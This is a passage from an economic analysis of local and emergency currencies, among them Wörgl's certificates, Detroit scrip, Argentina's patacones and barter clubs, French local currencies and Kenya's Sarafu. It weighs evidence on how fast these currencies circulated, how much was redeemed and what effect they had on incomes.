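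The best argument for the certificates is that they let the town pay for roads with back taxes it had been unable to collect. A relief worker spent his certificates at the baker's. The baker, who owed back taxes and had no schillings to spare, paid them with the certificates, and the town could then use the same certificates for the next week's wages. Schillings could have circulated the same way, and the town needed schillings to buy the certificates in the first place, but more of them would have gone to suppliers in Innsbruck or been saved. This account of what the certificates added seems plausible, but a town can collect its back taxes this way only once, because each debt disappears when somebody pays it.

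### The certificates that went to the bank

Many certificates never made that trip. Exchanging a certificate for schillings cost 2%, while keeping it cost 1% a month in stamps. Fisher thought the exchange fee would discourage people from cashing in, which is true for someone who will spend the note within a few weeks. But anyone who wants to keep the money for longer than two months does better to pay the 2% once and hold schillings, which need no stamps. The stamp charge therefore pushed savers out of the local currency, as Keynes's objection would predict, and they could exchange their certificates at the same bank that held the reserve.

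September has collected the surviving evidence on how many people redeemed their certificates. Alex von Muralt, who studied the scheme in 1933, wrote that holders redeemed 34,500 schillings' worth in the first nine months. According to two other accounts, the redemption fee raised 1,326 schillings, which at 2% means redemptions of 66,300. One cites council minutes and dates the sum to December 1932, while the other gives it for the whole experiment. The reserve meant to guarantee the certificates was 12,000 schillings.

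September leans towards the higher figure because two accounts support it. The lower one looks safer, because the table of municipal income that Ottacher reproduces lists the same 1,326.80 schillings as exchange fees and sales of notes to collectors together. Redemptions of 34,500 would have produced 690 schillings in fees, leaving 637 for the collectors' notes and any fees after March 1933. Souvenir hunters had taken about a third of the certificates by that summer, so a sum of that size is not surprising.

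Even the lower figure for redemptions, 34,500 schillings, is nearly three times the 12,000-schilling reserve. This doesn't prove that the reserve was ever short, because it could have been topped up over the nine months. After the 2% fee, the bank would have paid out 33,810 schillings, so at least 21,810 must have been added. On the higher figure, the bank would have paid out 64,974, and at least 52,974 must have been added. The money most likely came from the town, which would have bought redeemed certificates back from the trustees so that it could pay wages with them again.

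The town in effect paid that part of the wage bill in schillings. Suppose the 1932 works cost 100,000 schillings, of which a grant for materials covered 12,000 and the town paid the other 88,000 in certificates. If holders cashed in 34,500, certificates that stayed in use covered at most 53,500 schillings of the works, a little over half. If they cashed in 66,300, that maximum falls to 21,700, about a fifth. The calculation is rough, because the dates don't quite match and some of the redeemed certificates came from the salaries of regular staff. One municipal secretary recalled that in winter, when the relief works had slowed down and the certificates were falling out of favour, the staff took theirs straight downstairs to the bank on payday.

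September suggests that redemptions on this scale could have been very costly for the town, and compares the lower figure with a municipal revenue of 55,111 schillings in 1931. That must be a narrow measure of revenue, since the total in the mayor's report is almost six times as large. The town also got a certificate for every schilling it paid in, so it lost nothing compared with paying wages in cash. But it needed cash, which the certificates were supposed to save.

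The records that could settle the matter no longer exist. Much of the town's bookkeeping was lost in the Second World War, and according to the institute that keeps the Wörgl archive, the daily exchange records were destroyed in the 1960s. Deposits into the reserve are known only for the first two months, when they totaled 9,006 schillings. So nobody can say how often the town had to refill the reserve, how many redeemed certificates went back into circulation, or how much of the relief workers' pay was exchanged for schillings within days.

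The missing deposits also cast doubt on another often-cited piece of evidence. Fisher was impressed that in August 1932 the Raiffeisen bank took in 6,591 schillings more than it paid out, after a year of net withdrawals. If the bank counted the town's payments into the reserve as deposits, those payments could explain most of the surplus.

### What made the certificates move so fast

According to Ottacher, the certificates passed through the town treasury about 36 times a year, or once every ten days. The mayor told Fisher that the first wages came back 20 times a month, which seems implausible unless he was measuring something different. Either way, the money moved quickly, and Gesell's followers attribute this to the stamp.

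The timing suggests that people paid taxes with the certificates because they owed taxes, not to escape the charge. The mayor's son, who wrote a thesis on the experiment in 1957, reported that all of the first wage payment came back as taxes almost on the first day. Kuhn says the certificates kept their full value for a month, so there was no charge to escape yet. Von Muralt found that certificates made up 90% of the arrears paid. The economist Alfred Hornung, the scheme's sharpest critic, thought the arrears were perhaps the only thing that kept it going.

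Ottacher disagrees with Hornung and credits the charge with a larger effect. Residents tended to pay their taxes around the turn of the month to avoid buying stamps, and a few paid in advance. This is good evidence that people noticed the charge, but paying taxes early helps the town's cash flow without increasing sales in local shops.

Stamps brought in only 679 schillings in all. With an average of 5,490 schillings in circulation, a 1% stamp on every note at 13 month-ends would have raised about 714. These rough averages suggest that holders stamped nearly all the notes, and that the income was low because so few notes were in circulation. Ottacher, however, takes the low income as a sign that most people managed to avoid the stamps.

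By the mayor's figures, residents had paid off two-thirds of the 118,000 schillings of arrears within a year. September estimates that they would have paid the rest in the second year, and that the town would then have needed another reason for people to want certificates. Before then, the central bank objected to the scheme, the town withdrew the certificates in the autumn of 1933, and Austria's administrative court upheld the ban that November. The town laid off 40 relief workers in October and another 40 in November.

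### The Chiemgauer and the euro

The effect of the charge is easier to see in the Chiemgauer, which Gelleri started with school pupils in 2003, because tax debts played no part in it. Its notes at first lost 2% of their value every quarter, or 8% a year, and the organisers later cut the charge to 3% every half-year. Businesses pay a 5% fee to change Chiemgauer back into euros. Around 2010, a few hundred thousand Chiemgauer were in circulation and people used them for several million euros' worth of trade a year, so each one changed hands roughly ten times. Supporters often say this is about three times as fast as the euro.

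The comparison favours the Chiemgauer because most euros are savings. A household that spends 2,000 euros a month and has 10,000 euros in the bank turns its money over 2.4 times a year, but the roughly 1,000 euros it needs for everyday payments turn over 24 times. If the household kept local notes just for groceries, they would seem to circulate ten times as fast as its euros, even without a charge. The charge is also very small over such short periods. At 8% a year, holding 50 Chiemgauer for two weeks costs about 15 cents.

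Godschalk (2012), in *Does Demurrage Matter for Complementary Currencies?*, also doubts that the charge explains the speed. But a small second currency doesn't automatically circulate fast. WIR has no holding charge, and in 2003 each of its credits changed hands only about twice. The ban on cashing out explains this at least as well as Gesell's theory does. A WIR member with more credits than it can spend has to keep them, so they still count in the stock. A Bavarian shop with too many Chiemgauer pays its 5% and hands them in, so the slow notes drop out of the figures. Isolating the charge's effect would require two otherwise similar currencies, one with it and one without. The cut from 8% to 6% a year is too small to reveal much.

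Rösl (2006), in *Regional Currencies in Germany*, a discussion paper for the German central bank, objects to the charge even if it works. People hold money because it is convenient, and a charge makes them hold less than they would like, much as inflation does. Suppose residents would keep 100,000 in notes without a charge and 80,000 with a charge of 8% a year. They pay 6,400 a year, which somebody else receives. They also lose some convenience from holding 20,000 less. This loss is usually approximated as half the charge times the reduction, which is 800 a year here, and nobody receives it. The actual losses in Germany were negligible because so little regional money was in circulation.

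This is a fair criticism for an economy that is working normally. Gesell had in mind a town where many bakers and carpenters are out of work, and there even a little extra trade could be worth far more than 800 a year. Gelleri defends the charge as an incentive that people can avoid by spending their notes, and adds that nobody has to use the currency. That answer works well for shoppers who choose to buy Chiemgauer, but less well for Wörgl's relief workers, who agreed to take their certificates when the alternative was having no job.

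## Emergency currencies in fiscal crises: American scrip and Argentina

Wörgl had to deposit a schilling in the bank before paying out a schilling in certificates. Many American cities in the 1930s, and about half of Argentina's provinces around 2001, paid staff and suppliers in paper without such a deposit. The paper had value mainly because the cities and provinces promised to accept it for taxes.

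### From payroll to tax office

Suppose a city owes a teacher $100 but has only $20 in cash. It pays the other $80 in $10 notes, each of which will settle $10 of city tax. The teacher buys groceries with one of the notes. The grocer uses it to pay $10 of property tax, and the city cancels it. The city has paid for $10 of teaching without spending cash, but it collects $10 less cash in tax. Until the note was cancelled, first the teacher and then the grocer were lending the city $10.

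A shopkeeper who owes no city tax can still take the note if somebody who does owe tax will buy it. The price depends on how soon a taxpayer can use the note. If residents owe $1 million this spring and the city has issued $800,000 in notes, taxpayers can use all of them then. If it has issued $3 million, taxpayers will have to hold most of the notes for later tax bills. A buyer who wants a 20% return for waiting a year would pay $8.33 for a $10 note (10 / 1.2).

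American cities had long borrowed against future taxes, because property tax came in on a few fixed dates while wages went out all year. *Tax Anticipation Scrip as a Form of Local Currency in the USA* (Gatch, 2012) describes how some of them paid employees and suppliers when banks stopped lending. By 1933 some 2,000 local governments had missed debt payments, and bank closures had locked up the deposits of others. Fourteen states let local authorities split their short-term debt into notes in small, round denominations and pay employees and suppliers directly with them. Nearly a hundred local governments issued these notes, called tax anticipation scrip.

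### Detroit and Chicago

Detroit issued the most scrip, $41.9 million in three batches between April 1933 and April 1934. It paid its employees 20% in cash and 80% in scrip, and its suppliers entirely in scrip. The notes carried 5% interest, came in denominations from $1 to $1,000, and could be used to pay current and overdue taxes, water bills and other city fees.

At first the notes sold for as little as 75 cents on the dollar. Then a committee of industrialists set up a $1 million fund to support the price, and exchange bureaus let shops swap their scrip for cash from large taxpayers. The bureaus had to operate outside the city limits because the council had made it illegal to trade scrip at a discount. The price soon returned to par. Taxpayers paid with so many notes that the city had retired the first batch by August, before the notes were due.

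Monmouth County, New Jersey, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. By June 1935 it had issued $2.4 million in scrip, of which only $380,000 was still outstanding. The notes promised 5% interest in 1937, but those used to pay taxes before then earned nothing, so the county paid no interest on most of what it borrowed.

Chicago's Board of Education also paid its teachers in tax anticipation warrants, with dismal results. The warrants ranged from $10 to $500, which made them hard to spend in shops, and the board had no firm plan for redeeming them. Banks refused to cash them, the big department stores would not take them, and other shops accepted them only at a steep discount. When the local utility company took them for small payments, teachers desperate for cash overwhelmed it with requests for change.

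Tax backing was not enough by itself, but scrip without it did worse. Barter groups' scrip disappeared when the groups did, and most stamp scrip failed because people would not buy the stamps. Scrip accepted for taxes circulated for years in some places, and into the early 1940s in a few. People who owe tax can use it whether or not they believe in the scheme. Wörgl's residents tolerated stamps, but they also had tax arrears to pay off with the scrip.

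### Who paid for the discount

Joel Harper, whose 1948 survey Gatch cites, found discounts of up to 10% in at least 19 of 74 municipal issues. Some discounts were larger. Carl Chatters, a specialist in city finance, told a Senate committee in January 1933 that employees were losing 15% to 20% when they cashed their scrip, after wage cuts of about the same size. A teacher paid entirely in scrip who took a 15% pay cut and then lost another 15% cashing the scrip would have kept about 72% of the old salary.

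Part of that loss went to those who bought the scrip at a discount. In Atlantic City, where small shops resisted the scrip, the discount widened to as much as 20%, and the large resort hotels bought it to pay their taxes. A hotel that paid $800 for $1,000 of scrip saved $200 on its tax bill, at the seller's expense. Such trades move money from wage earners to property owners, which is the wrong direction for a scheme meant to help people who have lost income.

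### Gatch's conditions for ordinary times

Gatch sets four conditions for using such a currency outside a crisis. Shops must be able to absorb the notes, even though they have to pay outside suppliers in national money. The government must also be able to absorb them. Taxes must be large enough to create demand for the notes, and there must be a way to move notes from people who have them to people who owe tax. In Owosso, Michigan, the chamber of commerce redirected scrip that had piled up in certain shops to residents with tax bills.

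The condition on the government is the hardest to meet, because taxpayers prefer to pay in scrip and keep their dollars. Suppose a city collects $1 million a year and owes $400,000 to bondholders, who want dollars. If taxpayers pay $700,000 in scrip, the city receives only $300,000 in dollars and must default or borrow. A debt burden of this size is realistic, since debt payments took more than 40% of Detroit's budget. Michigan tried to limit the risk by capping scrip at 85% of current taxes due, 60% of overdue taxes and 25% of future taxes.

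The same arithmetic would apply to a government that paid people an income in tax credits, and to a town whose residents permanently lose their wages. Unpaid taxes create demand for scrip at first, but if property values and incomes stay low, later tax bills will be low too.

Gatch found little evidence beyond anecdotes that people used scrip for purchases unconnected with taxes. In Atlanta it served more to finance the city than as a local currency. If most notes went from teachers to grocers to the tax office, they protected people who already had public jobs. An unemployed mechanic gained only if the scrip meant a teacher could afford a car repair.

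### Argentina's provincial paper

Argentine law contributed to the country's shortage of money in 2001. It fixed the peso at one US dollar and allowed the central bank to issue more pesos only if its reserves grew. Reserves fell that year, and pesos in circulation fell from 15.1 billion to 11.0 billion, according to *Bonos, cuasi monedas y política económica* (Schvarzer and Finkelstein, 2003), a University of Buenos Aires study.

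The province of Buenos Aires was heading for a deficit of US$1 billion in the second half of 2001. Its bonds yielded 37%, and few investors would lend it more (Taipei Times, 2001). Faiola's *Hard Times Tarnish a Sterling Symbol* reports that it could not pay its suppliers, its pensioners or its 180,000 employees. So it paid them in patacones, small bonds that people could spend like cash. The province's economy minister said the alternative was to cut wages and deepen the recession.

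Numisquare's *1 Peso*, a catalogue entry for collectors, quotes the law behind the patacones. The province would pay 107% of face value in July 2002, and a creditor paid in patacones had no further claim. An investor who wanted the market return of 37% would have paid about 78 pesos for a 100-peso note (107 / 1.37), but a shopkeeper could use it to pay 100 pesos of tax. Because people could pay taxes with the notes, the province could borrow at 7%, mostly from people who had little choice, when bond investors wanted 37%.

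The federal government then issued the Lecop, which paid no interest and was accepted for national taxes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) endorsed the Lecop because it could finance deficits without openly breaking the currency law. In December 2001 the government froze bank deposits, and in January the stock of patacones and Lecop rose from about 2 billion pesos to over 4 billion.

By December 2002 there were 12 such currencies, with a total face value of 7.6 billion pesos:

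| Paper | Issuer | Million pesos |
|---|---|---|
| Lecop | Federal government | 3,225 |
| Patacón | Buenos Aires province | 2,705 |
| Lecor | Córdoba | 800 |
| Nine others | Other provinces | 914 |

Together the emergency currencies equalled about 40% of the pesos in circulation. Schvarzer and Finkelstein call them a "necessary evil", and the evidence supports this for the first months. In late 2001 the patacón and the Lecop replaced almost half of the pesos that had disappeared that year. But in the first quarter of 2002, pesos and emergency currencies together came to 7.9% of GDP, compared with a usual 5.2% in pesos alone. This comparison overstates the patacón's usefulness by counting it as equal to a peso, and many bank deposits were frozen at the time. By the end of 2002, though, after the freeze was lifted, Schvarzer and Finkelstein thought the country was close to having too much money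 and advised against issuing more emergency currency.

According to the television channel El Doce, early reports put Córdoba's issue of Lecor at 100 million pesos. The province then decided to print 300 million, and more than 800 million eventually entered circulation.

Taxpayers also used bonds to pay their taxes, as Gatch would expect. The federal tax office took 25.7% of its 2002 revenue in bonds, and 38.4% in August, according to Notife's *El 21,5 por ciento de los impuestos se cobra en bonos*. These figures include other government debt as well as the Lecop and the patacón, but in either case the state was getting back its own debt when it needed pesos.

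### How the patacón ended

When the first patacones fell due in July 2002, the province redeemed them with a new series due in 2006, so people who had saved them for a year hoping for pesos got another bond. Théret, who has studied these provincial currencies, argues that the public will accept them only if the issuer guarantees their face value. The exchange seems to break that rule, yet the notes stayed in use, presumably because people could still pay taxes with them. The due date on Detroit's scrip had been a formality for the same reason.

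Redemption began in earnest in 2003, when President Duhalde agreed with nine provinces to retire the paper, as Central Banking's *Argentine gov't to withdraw quasi-currencies* reported. The central bank (BCRA) started in May by taking in Lecop through tax payments and buying Lecor by tender. In June it withdrew paper with a face value of 1,232 million pesos, and in late July it offered to redeem up to 2,767 million in Lecop. It had finished by January 2004, according to the BCRA's *Informe de Inflación* (2004). The bank could replace the provinces' paper with pesos because the fixed exchange rate had ended in early 2002.

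The redemption also gives an idea of the discounts. By the end of June the BCRA had paid 110 million pesos less than face value, because it bought some of the paper at market prices. That is 9% of June's withdrawals alone, so the average discount on everything redeemed since May was a little lower. The discount on the part bought at market prices must have been higher than that average. These prices date from the paper's last months, when holders knew it would be exchanged for pesos. They may have lost considerably more in early 2002.

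Even a holder who got the full face value received pesos that had lost much of their worth. The peso fell to 3.90 to the dollar in June 2002, according to the IMF. This loss had nothing to do with the patacón, and people who had kept their savings in cash pesos suffered it too.

### The barter clubs

The patacón went mainly to people the province already owed money. People with no wage or pension could turn to the barter clubs, known as the *trueque*. The first club began in 1995 with about twenty people in a garage (Saiag 2010, *Interdépendances marchandes et solidarité par la monnaie dans le trueque argentin*). Members brought food, clothes or skills to a market and traded them for paper notes called créditos, which they could spend with other members. Nobody promised to exchange créditos for pesos, and holders had no general right to pay taxes with them.

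The news agency IPS puts the clubs' peak at nearly three million members and some 8,000 clubs, which would mean about ten million people benefited, counting members' families. Fernández Mayo writes in *El trueque solidario* that more than seven million people took part in 2002. The estimates may differ because they count families and occasional visitors differently, but by any of them the clubs were far larger than WIR or Sardex.

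People used créditos alongside pesos. Gómez (2019) counts five types of money in circulation at the time and argues that people used each for its own kind of trade to avoid the cost of converting one into another. Some could still profit from the differences between currencies. In *Money, Debt and Violence*, Saiag found wide disparities in how well members in Rosario could juggle créditos and pesos. Someone with a peso income could presumably buy flour in a shop and sell bread at the club, while a member with no pesos could buy only what the club's stalls offered.

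### What members gained

*Secondary currency* (Colacelli and Blackburn, 2009) gives the best estimate of the benefit, based on individuals surveyed in 2002 and 2003. People were more willing to accept the second currency when pesos were scarce, when it cost less to use than pesos, and when their other ways of trading worked badly. Users gained more than 15% of the average Argentine's monthly income. For a member who earned half the average, that would be over 30% of their own income.

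However, members chose to join, which makes the 15% harder to interpret. People with something to sell and free time were probably the most likely to join and stay. Colacelli and Blackburn use propensity scores, which estimate how likely each person was to take part based on their recorded characteristics, to compare users with similar people who didn't take part. This can correct for differences in age or schooling if the survey asked about them, but not for unrecorded differences such as bargaining skill or family business connections.

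The bias could also go the other way. Some people may have joined because they had just lost their jobs, and comparing them with non-users who were still working would make the gain look too small. In either case, the figure applies only to the people who took part. Before recommending clubs to displaced workers, one would want an estimate of what an unemployed person picked at random would have earned in a club.

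Colacelli and Blackburn also estimate the effect on the whole economy at 0.6% of GDP, leaving out sales of used goods, which involve no new production. Argentina's output had fallen by about 20% in three years, so the clubs offset only perhaps 2% or 3% of the loss, though that is a much larger share than WIR could have offset in a Swiss recession.

### The collapse of the crédito

IPS dates the first warning signs to October 2001, when people newly impoverished by the crisis flooded into the clubs. Many of them needed food and had little to offer that other members wanted. The usual explanation for the collapse also includes organisers issuing too many créditos and forgers printing more. The notes were paper, and no central ledger like WIR's recorded who had spent what, so it is hard to say how much damage the influx, the over-issue and the forgery each did.

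The equation of exchange shows why over-issue and forgery would be so destructive together. Suppose a club doubles its membership and gives the newcomers as many créditos as the old members had, but the supply of goods on sale rises by only 10%. If the notes change hands as often as before, prices rise by about 82% (2 / 1.1 = 1.82). Forged notes raise prices further because they add buying power without adding goods. Members with useful goods then have reason to stay at home or sell for pesos, which leaves even less for créditos to buy.

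The crédito would have had some support if people could have paid taxes with it. People who owed taxes still wanted patacones, even when the notes bought little bread. A crédito was worth only what other members would bring to the next market, so once members doubted that the others would come, they had no reason to come themselves.

The peso economy was also recovering. The BCRA reports that GDP grew by nearly 8% in 2003 and that employers created almost 700,000 jobs. If people use a second currency more when pesos are scarce, as Colacelli and Blackburn found, many members would have left even if every crédito had been genuine. The two causes came so close together that the membership figures cannot show how much each contributed to the decline. A later IPS report found about 500 clubs still operating, with tens of thousands of members.

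### Quick to start, quick to stop

Tax-backed scrip can spread within weeks because the government issuing it can pay its employees in it. A province with 180,000 employees can put a new currency in every town on payday, whereas WIR had to recruit its members one business at a time.

Scrip can end almost as quickly as it starts, usually because the issuer can get ordinary money again. Detroit went back to borrowing from banks in 1934. In 1935, Monmouth County agreed to replace its debts and remaining scrip with a 25-year bond that paid a lower interest rate than the scrip. Gatch found only one outright failure, in Erie, Pennsylvania, where most of a $300,000 issue was never honoured.

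Such paper can last for years, though. Tucumán and Jujuy, two provinces in northern Argentina, had issued their own in the mid-1980s, and Schvarzer and Finkelstein believe that some of those early issues stayed in use for more than fifteen years. These issues were small and circulated only in their home provinces.

Gatch thinks a permanent version would require the public to rethink what counts as legitimate money. Agustín Mario's "The Patacon Plan", in the International Journal of Community Currency Research (2024), nevertheless proposes a complementary currency for the economic development of Buenos Aires.

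## Local currencies in ordinary times: circulation, effects and survival

Many local currencies have started in places with plenty of national money. Krohn and Snyder (2008) point out in *An Economic Analysis of Contemporary Local Currencies in the United States* that more than 80 American communities have printed their own notes since 1991, mostly in years of low inflation and steady growth. In France, the number of local currencies grew tenfold between 2011 and 2019. Their organisers want to support small shops, keep spending local or encourage greener consumption. Because national money isn't scarce in these places, the notes have to offer users something that euros and dollars don't.

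### From the baker back to the issuer

By the end of 2019, 82 convertible local currencies were circulating in France, in areas covering nearly 30% of its municipalities (Lafuente-Sampietro, 2024, *Convertible Local Currencies for the Economic Development of Sustainable Communities*). Residents can buy the units on paper or in a digital account. They generally cannot change them back into euros, but member businesses can, often for a fee.

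Suppose a baker has taken 100 units of a local currency and the fee for converting them into euros is 5%. The baker can convert them into 95 euros and buy flour anywhere, or spend all 100 at a local mill that belongs to the network. The local mill is the better choice as long as its flour costs at most about 5% more (100 / 95 = 1.053). The fee for BerkShares, a currency in Massachusetts, is 1.5%, according to the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, so a local supplier can be only about 1.5% more expensive. If no mill in the region takes the notes, the baker will convert them whatever the fee.

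The number of payments each note makes follows the same arithmetic as leakage. If businesses respend a share *r* of the notes they receive and convert the rest, then on average:

payments per note = 1 / (1 − r)

If businesses respend 20% of their notes, each note is used for an average of 1.25 payments before it returns to the issuer. The average rises to two if they respend half and to five if they respend 80%. In each case, one of the payments is the resident's original purchase, which might well have been made in euros anyway.

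Organisers can raise *r* by recruiting their members' suppliers. The Eusko, in the French Basque Country, finds many of its business members this way and has 1,137 member organisations, by far the most of the nine currencies in Lafuente-Sampietro's study. But she points out that if a baker already buys from a mill in euros, recruiting the mill keeps the notes circulating without creating any new trade. The businesses that are easiest to recruit are often the ones that already deal with each other.

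The Bristol Pound, which has since closed, seems to have had little influence on where firms bought their supplies. Lafuente-Sampietro cites a 2018 study by Marshall and O'Neill, who concluded from 27 interviews that the currency did not affect local procurement or production.

Notes that can't be converted into dollars have the opposite problem, because they can pile up with businesses that have no way to spend them. In Ithaca, New York, where one Ithaca Hour is worth $10, more than 900 participants accepted Hours when Krohn and Snyder studied them, including a hospital and a credit union. A food co-op took in more Hours than it could spend, and by the end of 2007 it held $33,731 worth, about a third of all the Hours in circulation. It reduced the amount it would accept per purchase. If Hours had been convertible for a 5% fee, the co-op could have exchanged them all for dollars at a loss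 of about $1,700.

That would have required a reserve of dollars, which Ithaca did not have because it issued many of its Hours as grants, loans and gifts to new members. In 2006, for example, it granted 30 Hours, worth $300, to a school reading programme and the same amount to a charity for building repairs. Krohn and Snyder put that year's seigniorage at $5,550 after costs, or about $14 for every million dollars of income in the city.

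### Do member firms sell more?

French tax records provide the best evidence that they do. Lafuente-Sampietro obtained the membership lists of nine currencies and looked up the firms' turnover between 2010 and 2019. Her sample had 1,268 member firms and 3,334 non-member firms, matched by area, line of business, age, earlier turnover and other characteristics.

Her model compares each firm's turnover before and after it joined, and removes whatever happened to all firms in the same year:

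log of turnover = β × membership + firm effect + year effect + other characteristics + error

The firm effect controls for a business's permanent features, such as a good location, and the year effect controls for booms and slumps. β estimates the remaining difference in turnover associated with membership. If a member's turnover rises from 100 to 120 while similar non-members go from 100 to 108, the estimated effect is about 11% (120 / 108 ≈ 1.11).

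| Firms | Estimated effect on turnover |
|---|---|
| All members, compared with matched firms | +12% |
| All members, compared with randomly chosen firms | +16% |
| Microenterprises (fewer than 10 employees) | +9% |
| Small and medium-sized firms | +13% |
| Larger firms | None detected |

Lafuente-Sampietro suggests two reasons for the increase. People who hold local notes have to spend them with members, and accepting the notes signals a commitment to local and sustainable business, which may attract customers who pay in euros. In a survey by the French local currency movement, 74% of individual users and 40% of businesses said they had chosen at least one supplier because it used the same currency.

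Still, 12% is a surprisingly large gain for a small shop to get from a currency that most of its neighbours don't use. The median member firm had a turnover of about €151,000 when it first appeared in the data, so 12% would be about €18,000 a year, or €350 a week.

Some of the 12% is probably growth that would have happened anyway, because the future members were apparently growing faster before they joined. In the study's appendix, their median turnover rose by 18% between the first year of observation and the year before joining, compared with 3% for the matched firms. They were ahead at all the other deciles too. Firm effects remove permanent differences between businesses, but not differences in how fast they are growing. Lafuente-Sampietro acknowledges that firms may join during a period of growth or after a change of management.

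Some of the gain may also have come from nearby non-member firms. The matched firms are in the same areas, so a customer who switches from a non-member to a member raises sales on one side of the comparison and lowers them on the other. If one shop gains 5% and its rival loses 5%, the measured effect is about 10%, even though the town's total sales have not risen. Lafuente-Sampietro thinks this bias is small because the areas contain so many firms. She also notes that these currencies are meant to favour their own members, even at the expense of others.

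The model holds the number of employees constant, which is the most important detail for people looking for work. It estimates how much more a member sells with a given number of staff, and it attributes any extra sales that come with extra hiring at least partly to the hiring. The result is therefore not evidence that member firms hired more people.

### Do whole towns earn more?

Krohn and Snyder tested whether local currencies affected incomes in 996 American cities. Fourteen had an active local paper currency in 2004, and another 33 had tried one and abandoned it. They estimated how much income per head should have grown between 1989 and 1999, given each city's population, starting income, education, unemployment, industry, public spending and region. Average growth was about 37%. Income per head grew 1.2 percentage points less than expected in cities with an active currency, and 0.2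 points more in those that had abandoned one. Neither difference is statistically significant.

Fare and Ould Ahmed, in *Why Are Complementary Currency Systems Difficult to Grasp within Conventional Economics?*, object that Krohn and Snyder did not compare the volume of local currency with the total volume of money. The figures for Ithaca support this objection. About $100,000 worth of Hours circulated there in 2005, in a city whose residents had earned about $393 million in 1999. Even on the very generous assumptions that each note changed hands ten times a year and every purchase was new income, Hours would have added only $1 million, or about 0.25%, to residents' income. The margin of error on Krohn and Snyder's estimate for active currencies is nearly 3 percentage points either way, so they could have missed an effect ten times that size.

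Some of the currencies had also started late in the decade, which would have made any effect even harder to find. The objection is a reason not to conclude that local currencies have failed, but a currency too small to have a detectable effect on a city's income is also too small to replace much of the city's wages.

A later study of BerkShares, Matti and Zhou's *Money is money* (2021), made a more careful comparison using the synthetic control method. This method combines places without the currency into a composite that closely tracks the county before the currency starts, then treats any later gap between the two as the estimated effect. Matti and Zhou found no discernible effect on the number of businesses, unemployment or income per head, or on the rates at which businesses opened, closed, grew or shrank. They caution against relying on such currencies for economic development.

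These results are compatible with the French ones. Member firms could be taking sales from non-member firms while the county as a whole gains nothing, or the gains could be real but too small to detect at the county level. The evidence so far is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Most of the wider literature offers weaker evidence. Michel and Hudon (2015), in *Community currencies and sustainable development*, examined more than a thousand publications and kept 48 studies that met their standard. Only three of these compared members with a matched control group. Of the 42 that looked at economic effects, 21 concluded that the currency's activity was too small to matter to the local economy, though nine of those 21 found that it mattered to marginalised people. Fifteen reported that members became more employable, but only three of those 15 found that the currency had directly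 created jobs.

Much of this research concerns LETS (local exchange trading systems), small mutual credit networks in which neighbours trade goods and services. Michel and Hudon cite British research by Williams and colleagues, which put average trade at £70 per person per year. Members would not otherwise have acquired 27.4% of what they bought through LETS. If that share applies to the value of their trade, each person gained about £19 a year in extra purchases. In Seyfang's study of two LETS, only 3 of 45 people had found that the schemes helped them cope with unemployment, and 2 had learned skills useful in ordinary jobs.

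Michel and Hudon found much more agreement about the social benefits. Thirty of the 39 studies that looked for them reported that the currency had strengthened the community, often because members met new people. Fare and Ould Ahmed argue that judging these currencies by their economic effects misses much of their purpose. That is reasonable for people who join to meet their neighbours, but someone who has lost a salary still needs the economic benefits.

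### Sarafu and the pandemic in Kenya

Local currencies seem to have larger effects in poor places and during crises, and Sarafu, a digital currency in Kenya, operated under both conditions. Grassroots Economics, a non-profit foundation, created it in January 2020 by merging several earlier local currencies. Users opened an account with a mobile phone number and made payments through simple menus.

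*Circulation of a digital community currency* (Mattsson, Criscione and Takes, 2022) analyses the payment records up to June 2021. Over that period, registered accounts rose from 8,354 to almost 55,000. From April 2020, as the pandemic disrupted ordinary trade, monthly payments reached almost ten times their February level. By the end of the period, payments were falling back towards that level in the areas where use had grown most.

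Mattsson and colleagues think the surge probably happened because people use such currencies more when the economy weakens. But Grassroots Economics was also expanding the scheme. It had begun working with the Red Cross in January, and in March it launched Sarafu in Mukuru, a district of Nairobi. In rural Kinango Kwale, where the foundation had worked for years, the currency spread mainly by word of mouth, which is better evidence that people wanted it. The national totals don't separate the effect of the crisis from that of the expansion.

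The average user did not pay with Sarafu often. Around 40,000 accounts made a little over 400,000 payments in 18 months, or about ten each, although many users joined partway through.

Payments stayed local. Mattsson and colleagues sorted accounts into groups using an algorithm that keeps as much money as possible within each group. Payments within five large groups, most of them confined to a single region, made up 99.7% of the total value, and payments within 37 smaller subgroups made up 96.5%. The average user shared a subgroup with about 2,000 others, two-thirds of whom did a different kind of work. Short rings of payments, like those in Sardex, were more common than chance would predict. Community savings and lending groups were often local hubs, as were a few faith leaders.

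Mattsson and colleagues conclude that such a currency is more likely to succeed where people already do many kinds of work. A farmer, for example, has little use for tokens that buy only another farmer's maize. A town whose residents have all lost the same kind of job would therefore be a difficult place to start such a currency.

*Complementary Currencies for Humanitarian Aid* (Ussher et al., 2021) recommends that aid agencies use local currencies alongside cash and vouchers. A family that receives cash can spend it on goods from anywhere, and a shop usually redeems a voucher after one purchase. A local token can pass from the family to a shop and then to a local farmer, creating links between producers that may outlast the aid. Ussher and colleagues found that the variety of goods on offer in the Kenyan network grew even when participation was falling.

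One of the paper's four authors founded Grassroots Economics, and the paper's evidence comes mainly from that foundation's transaction records. The records can show that a token passed from a shop to a farmer, but not whether the family would have been better off with shillings. To find out, aid agencies would need to compare families who received tokens with similar families who received cash at the same cost, and neither of the two Sarafu studies does this. Lafuente-Sampietro cites one Kenyan estimate of income, from a 2011 evaluation of Eco-Pesa, an earlier currency, which found that small traders who joined earned 22% more on average. These traders had chosen to join, as had members of Argentina's barter clubs, so the currency itself may not explain their higher earnings.

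### Time banks and their coordinators

Time banks need somebody to run them, though they need no reserve of money. Xu and colleagues describe six stages in the life of a time bank: planning, launch, development, a handover from the founders, a period with no coordinator, and closure. Not every time bank goes through all of them, and one can close at any point.

Much of the early work in a time bank goes into running it, and in some young time banks members earned credits for this in up to 90% of exchanges. In others, plenty of members offered help but hardly any would accept it. Members of a church-based scheme in Toledo, Ohio, didn't think it right to accept services they could have paid for. In Houma, Louisiana, members thought it was selfish to expect something in return, so they saved up their credits and the exchanges stopped.

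Later the main danger is that coordinators become exhausted. Only about a quarter of the time banks in the sample had a paid lead coordinator, and several former coordinators said they had left because the work never ended. The time bank in Media, Pennsylvania, spent so long looking for new leaders that all the offers and requests on its website expired. Without a coordinator, experienced members can still call people they know, but newcomers don't know whom to ask, and people who have just lost a job would usually be newcomers.

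### How long they last

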